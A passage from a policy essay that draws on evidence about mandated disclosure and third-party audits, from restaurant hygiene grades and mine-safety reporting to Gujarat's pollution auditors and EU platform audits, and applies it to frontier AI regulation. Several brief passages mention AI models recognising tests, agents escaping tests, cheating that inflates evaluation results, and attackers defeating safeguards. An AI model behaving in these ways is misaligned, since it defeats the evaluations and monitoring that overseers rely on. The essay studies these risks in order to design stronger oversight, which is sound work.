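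The corrected estimate is also imprecise. For the original five years, it puts the effect of compulsory display at zero, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better designs could miss even a substantial effect. There is therefore no longer evidence for a 20% health benefit, but a smaller one remains possible.

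Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. Customers probably responded to the grades, but without the hospital result it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Even a favourable account by Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure laws, mentions some evidence of growing leniency, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

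### Mine-safety records

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, a US company must also tell investors within four business days. The government had published the same records on its website since 2000, but few people visited it.

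Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to 151 of these companies with mines whose owners were not registered. Citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Miners in the coal mines they studied also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The 2017 journal version reports effects in the same direction, according to the abstract in *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a University of Chicago business school page.

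The pressure seems to have come from investors. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after it reported a citation for imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible. Investors reacted less when the same kind of citation appeared only on the government's website.

The results could also reflect public pressure, if the disaster put more of it on registered companies than on others. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and both groups responded to it alike. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so part of the 13% fall in injuries could be under-reporting. The 11% fall in citations is more reliable because inspectors issue the citations.

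### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American factories must report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes the figures in the inventory. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

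That fall is much weaker evidence than it looks. The rule covered the whole country, so there was no obvious comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Factories can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and in 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured ones.

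They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many natural sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives about 30% for the digit 1 and under 5% for 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Rounding and crude estimates can break the pattern too, so this doesn't prove fraud. It does mean that some of the celebrated reduction may have happened only on paper.

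### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that statisticians can't observe.

In a hypothetical example, a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die, so her overall death rate is 2.8%. She may be tempted to stop accepting the very sick, because her rate would then fall to 1%. But if those 20 patients face a 20% risk of death without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 would rise from 2.8 to 4.8.

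Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used the records of about 1.77 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards on bypass surgery, with other states. They included patients who never had surgery. Bypass operations became more common after the report cards, but only among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was less clear. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

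Earlier studies, which counted only the patients who had surgery, had found that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues also found an apparent improvement when they counted only those patients. The published measure could therefore improve while patients as a whole did worse.

The report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers only a few years, and hospitals may have improved later. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a post on the blog Healthcare Economist, cites later work by Yijuan Chen and Jürgen Meinecke and concludes that public report cards both improve quality and increase the selection of patients.

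### New York City's hiring law

The closest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

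The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

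For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices in late 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how managers use the score. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call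 this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

By November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports. The results that employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry had said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer might reasonably prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

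Enforcement was also weak. The law relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know how an employer uses its software, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints in two years. In an audit published in December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The staff also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and operators directed only three correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

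Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) predicts that the gap in enforcement "won't last". Firms that advise employers on compliance benefit from such predictions, so actual penalties would be better evidence that enforcement has improved.

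A missing transparency report under California's SB 53 is similarly hard to interpret, because the developer may simply have decided that its update was not a "substantial modification".

### How readers treat silence

The economic theory in the opening section predicts that readers will assume the worst when a seller says nothing. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a laboratory study first circulated in 2015. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the player who knew the number earned more for a higher guess.

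Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, players would have revealed every number from 2 upwards, and silence would have meant 1. But the guessers overestimated the numbers of silent players, so players benefited from hiding low ones. The guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing, but real buyers seldom get such quick and clear feedback.

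The best firms may also choose not to disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary hygiene-grading system, found that some of the better A-grade restaurants did not reveal their grades, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants disclosed theirs to stand out. A well-known developer might similarly rely on its reputation and publish little. A buyer therefore can't safely infer either good or bad results from a missing test.

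### Does mandated disclosure work?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure has been a "spectacular failure". In their account, legislators like disclosure because it costs the state little and almost nobody opposes it. Each new duty seems reasonable, but together the duties produce far more text than anyone can read. They add that most people lack the knowledge to use what they do read, and would often prefer advice. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that a person would need hundreds of hours a year to read and decide on every company's privacy terms, which supports the claim that there is too much to read.

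Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil took a more hopeful view in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argued that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's ordinary decisions. Users have to see the information when they make a choice, understand it and act on it. The organisations that disclose must then notice the users' response and have a reason to improve. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits this account well because customers can read it quickly and choose another restaurant.

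Both optimists and sceptics about disclosure relied on the Los Angeles study. It was a leading example for Fung, Graham and Weil, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated it as a case of simplification that worked, according to Ho and colleagues. Without its health result, the optimists have one fewer clear success. But the mining evidence counts against the sceptics, because safety seems to have improved because investors read mining companies' financial reports, which few members of the public do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about long documents aimed at ordinary consumers, but the evidence doesn't support extending their verdict to every kind of reader.

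### Testing frontier AI disclosure

These studies suggest that disclosure needs five things to succeed: a simple measure that users can compare, attentive users, the ability to switch, a metric that is hard to game, and data that somebody has checked. No single study tests all five, so the list is a reasonable but unproven reading of the evidence.

Buyers can't compare Anthropic's "not CB-2" with OpenAI's "Critical" the way diners compare restaurants' simple letter grades, because each company wrote its own scale and the two ratings cover different dangers. Illinois's machine-readable summaries will make results easier to collect but not to compare. A single safety grade would hide differences between risks.

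**Disclosure needs an attentive user.** *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study in San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning on the worst ones reduced it by a further 9%. The city had already published the scores, so the gain came from putting them where customers were choosing. Most buyers won't read a 79-page system card, but investors and insurers have more reason to. The mine study suggests that requiring listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta to include serious AI incidents in their financial reports would be an inexpensive improvement.

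A company can often switch from one model to another, and losing a large customer would hurt the developer. But the people at risk from a biological weapon may not be customers. Families near a chemical plant and miners with no other employer nearby were in a similar position. In such cases, investors, regulators or staff have to apply the pressure instead.

**A hard-to-game metric.** Frontier developers have more room to game their results than the surgeons had, because they design the tests as well as choosing the cases. If readers judge a developer by its model's failures, the developer can write easier tests, stop early or test less often. This can happen without bad intentions, since a team short of time will naturally drop the test that causes the most trouble. Models that recognise tests add a problem that surgery doesn't have. Publishing the planned tests in advance would help, as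 would letting outsiders choose some of them.

**Checked data.** Government inspectors grade restaurants and cite mines, while factories estimate their own releases and employers in New York City choose their own auditors. Frontier AI developers are closer to the factories and employers, because most of their claims rest on tests they ran themselves. Illinois's audits will improve on this from 2028, but the Comptroller's findings in New York City show that the responsible agency can miss problems when it looks only briefly at the published documents.

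Frontier AI disclosure therefore does reasonably well only on switching, and only for customers. This suggests that the current laws will have modest effects, but it doesn't justify repealing them, because regulators and outside researchers can use a detailed card that ordinary buyers ignore.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All of these fields have regular, countable harms. Los Angeles hospitals admitted an average of 213 salmonella patients a year in the late 1990s, and laboratories confirmed about 1,700 cases, yet economists can't say whether hygiene grades prevented any. Nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes, so the effect of disclosure on them would probably be even harder to measure.

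Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without disclosure laws and 0.5% with them. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years would be about 61% without the laws and 78% with them. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the laws had worked, even if they had halved the risk. Readers of system cards would also lack the repeated feedback that made the laboratory players more sceptical.

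Market pressure is also weaker when the potential harm is very large. Investors in a mining company lose money when a mine closes or the company pays a fine, so its share price can reflect much of the danger. If an AI company worth $10 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its shareholders could lose no more than the $10 billion, so even perfectly informed investors would have too little reason to demand safety.

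The best available substitute is to measure smaller events that might precede a catastrophe, such as agents escaping tests or attackers defeating safeguards. The mine study is somewhat encouraging because citations and injuries fell together. But researchers can check that link against mining's long record of accidents, while nobody yet knows how well agents' escapes from tests predict a catastrophe.

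A bare count of such events could also make a company look better because it monitors less. If Pell and a competitor each have 20 escapes a year, but Pell monitors half of its agents' work and the competitor monitors all of it, Pell might report 10 escapes and the competitor 20. Developers should therefore publish the number of escapes together with how much their agents ran and what share of that activity they monitored.

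## What third-party certification has achieved in other fields

An outside audit improves a company's published figures only if the auditor reports what she finds, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how some factories got their pollution auditors and left the system unchanged for the rest.

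### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an annual audit. Under the ordinary system, the factory hired and paid its auditor. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and send its report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

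Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all described the audits as unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

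The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed such audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
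- Staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, they found this:

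| Old system | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely put a factory within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

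About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, doesn't show this difference because it reports a single 28% cut in "air and water pollutants".

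The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

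The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Factories that choose their own auditor can still pick a lenient one even if the fee is fixed, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Two comparisons, neither of them random, suggest what individual changes did. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories under the old system too.

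Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, a problem that better auditors can't solve. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeat the readings might eventually collude with auditors. They estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

According to 3ie, a development research funder that supported the study, Gujarat cited it when revising its audit scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL describes the change but gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since.

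### Factory inspections and company accounts

Clothing and electronics brands also send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each. They compared audits of the same factory to estimate how this number changed with the circumstances.

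| Circumstance | Violations found |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more of the company's courses | About one more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | Slightly more, but possibly by chance |

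A graduate degree made no detectable difference, so training in auditing seems to matter more than general education. More experienced teams found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody rechecked the auditors' findings. A team that reports fewer violations may have missed some, or the factory may have had fewer that day. However, Short and colleagues learned from interviews that the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient teams were sent to better factories.

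The effect of who paid is much smaller than the fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brand nearly always decided which suppliers to audit, even when the supplier paid. Changing only who pays may therefore achieve less than taking away the company's choice of auditor, but the two industries are too different for this comparison to establish that.

Companies still hire their own financial auditors, but since the early 2000s the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, which made it possible to compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

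Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors open to inspection with auditors in countries that refuse inspectors. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterward, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. These differences are indirect signs of better audits, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

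Other studies of the same programme found similar results. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries and found that a first inspection improved audits beyond any improvement from the threat of inspection. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that after inspectors criticised audit firms' work on internal controls, the firms gave more adverse opinions, gave them to clients that deserved them, and charged more.

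Shroff reports in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* that companies' reporting improved soon after the PCAOB inspected their foreign auditors, but the board published its inspection reports an average of 863 days later. Readers of those reports can't have caused the early improvement, so the auditors must have responded to the inspectors themselves.

### Breast implants with a valid certificate

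EU rules at the time required makers of high-risk medical devices to get approval from a "notified body", usually a private company authorised by a government to certify products. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. TÜV kept PIP's certificate in force for years while PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone.

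TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, which gave PIP time to hide the silicone. It never inspected PIP's business records or tested an implant. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP became insolvent, so women with the implants sued TÜV. One of them, a German patient named Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV could have detected the misconduct with unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of the records (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*).

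The law had not clearly required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced, examine devices or read business records. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they had no general duty to do so. They had to investigate further only when they had evidence that a device might break the rules, so a manufacturer that hid its fraud well was less likely to be investigated.

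The judges also said that a notified body's purpose is to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue it (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*). Those courts reached different conclusions. A French commercial court in Toulon held in 2013 that TÜV was liable even if PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest court revived the claims in 2018, and two appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in a 2020 case that a notified body could in principle owe patients compensation.

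The certificate was genuine throughout, and TÜV had checked roughly what the rules required. Patients and surgeons relied on the certificate as if it covered the implants. Newer EU rules require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certifier in the PIP case had too little contact with the product, whereas Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The law lets the FAA delegate this work because it doesn't have enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner.

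One new feature was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first presented it to the FAA as a low-power system, then made it about four times as powerful during development. Some of the FAA staff who needed to know did not learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor. False readings from that sensor triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

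A US House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety problems and failed to report them. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software.

There is a serious case for delegation, because airliners became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, who often knew the designs better than anyone in government. That record suggests that using the manufacturer's experts is less dangerous than failing to have anyone else review the design when it changes. The same risk arises when an auditor approves one version of an AI model and the developer then gives the model new tools. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers'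 employees who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for manufacturers that interfere with them.

### Audits of large online platforms

The nearest working model for AI audits is in the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 37, an online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to assess its compliance with the act every year. Some of the duties are simple, such as keeping a public database of advertisements. Others resemble a frontier developer's, such as assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" of the service, including harm to elections and human rights.

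*Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), a law article, counts independent audits among the most significant innovations of the EU's Digital Services Act. As in Illinois, the auditor must be independent and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform itself must verify the auditor's ability and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the early audits.

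Platforms had to publish their first reports by 28 November 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified overall opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms. KPMG (2026), however, found that 72% of opinions in the first year were positive, 17% were positive with comments, and 11% were negative.

Both can be right, because KPMG's percentages appear to concern separate obligations, and failing one can be enough to fail the overall opinion. If a platform had 25 obligations (a number chosen for illustration) and an independent 11% chance of failing each, it would pass all of them about 5% of the time. When almost every company fails the overall opinion, readers learn very little from it about which company is worse.

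In the second year, the share of negative opinions fell to 6%. KPMG, which audits platforms itself, calls this a steady improvement. The platforms may well have fixed what their auditors criticised, but the share would also have fallen if auditors had become more lenient. Nobody repeats these audits the way the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat.

X's case gives some reason to suspect this. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions even on matters that the European Commission was investigating, including how X managed systemic risk. X then replaced FTI, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), while most other platforms kept their auditors. X may have had other reasons, but firms that want to keep platforms as clients could still take the replacement as a warning against negative opinions.

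Critics also doubt the depth of the reports. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes unjustified gaps and auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law or properly assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. Auditors can check whether a platform has an advertising database, but there is no agreed way to measure harm to an election, which may help explain their reluctance. The post also praises some of what the reports revealed, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance.

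The Commission wanted each audit report to give a clear opinion on compliance, but its enforcement has not depended on those opinions. It opened its case against X in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 after its own investigation.

### The evidence for each design feature

The table sets these findings beside the American arrangements for AI.

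| Feature | Evidence | Illinois, from 2028 | California | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package | Developer | Developer; advisers suggest considering state assignment | Company |
| Who pays | Moderate; Short and colleagues found 8% fewer violations when suppliers paid | Developer | Developer | Company |
| Who re-checks the auditor | Strongest; Gujarat and the PCAOB studies agree | No one in particular | State can suspend or remove auditors once its registers open | No one |
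| Who sees the report | Good for regulators, weaker for the public | State and public, with redactions | No general duty to publish | Board committee |
| Who can be sued | Weak; the PIP cases came after the harm | Developer, by the state | Developer under other laws; state can refer auditors to the attorney general | No one, under the Accord itself |

Re-checking is the best supported measure because evidence from two different methods, in two very different professions, supports it. It is also the measure on which the Illinois act is weakest, since the act doesn't require routine re-checks of auditors who report no breaches. Legislators could add them without changing who hires the auditor, and developers would probably resist that less than having the state assign auditors.

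That would not remove the need for assignment. Duflo and colleagues note that if factories still choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when someone repeats its readings. The PCAOB evidence is more encouraging for a state that wants to let developers choose, since company auditors improved even though their clients still hired them. But PCAOB inspectors have detailed standards to apply, and inspectors in Illinois would have few.

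Audits can work without being published, but publication lets outsiders scrutinise them. In Gujarat the regulator read the reports and the worst polluters cleaned up, and the timing in Shroff's study suggests that auditors can improve before the public reads anything. Because the platform audits were public, researchers could criticise them and notice that X had dropped its critical auditor. The Accord sets no date for publishing anything, so outsiders may never learn that a company has replaced an auditor, or why.

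Liability is the hardest feature to judge. Compensation mattered to PIP's victims after the company became insolvent. But TÜV worked for years without knowing whether patients could sue it, and there is no comparison group to show whether knowing would have made it more careful. Legislators who make AI auditors liable should do so mainly because it is fair to the people harmed, since there is little evidence that it prevents harm.

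### Measuring a pollutant and judging a model

Gujarat's re-checks worked because two people could measure the same thing. The second team used the same method at the same outlet, and in the new system half of its visits came within ten days of the auditor's, so a large gap between the readings was good evidence of a bad audit. By contrast, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, though no one was dishonest. If a state paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat paid for accuracy, it might reward them for copying the second team's assumptions.

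*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes a similar problem for platforms, whose risk assessments range from illegal content to gender-based violence. An auditor can sample posts and estimate how many are illegal, if lawyers agree on what counts as illegal. An auditor judging whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-2 threshold has no comparable set of biological attacks to sample.

A pollution regulator also benefits from having many audits to check. Gujarat's trial used about 40 audit firms, many of which visited several factories. If an auditor faked results at ten factories and each had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI auditor who faked results for two clients would face only a 36% chance on the same terms. A state with ten large developers should therefore re-check part of every audit. If each audit cost $1 million, repeating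 a tenth of the work in each would cost about $1 million a year in total.

Gujarat's regulator also had stronger penalties. It could have a factory's electricity cut off, and often did in the worst cases. Illinois can only impose small fines and can't withdraw a model over a bad audit. So even if its auditors became as truthful as Gujarat's did, their reports might lead to less change.

Some parts of an AI audit resemble a pollution reading in that two careful people should get nearly the same answer, so a state could start re-checking them in the first year of audits. A second auditor could compare the date on Pell's risk assessment with the access logs, count the test runs that Pell left out of its system card, or repeat a published test on the same version of the model. For judgements such as "not CB-2", a second team would do better to write its own opinion before reading the first. If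 the two differ, the state would have to find out why before blaming either auditor.
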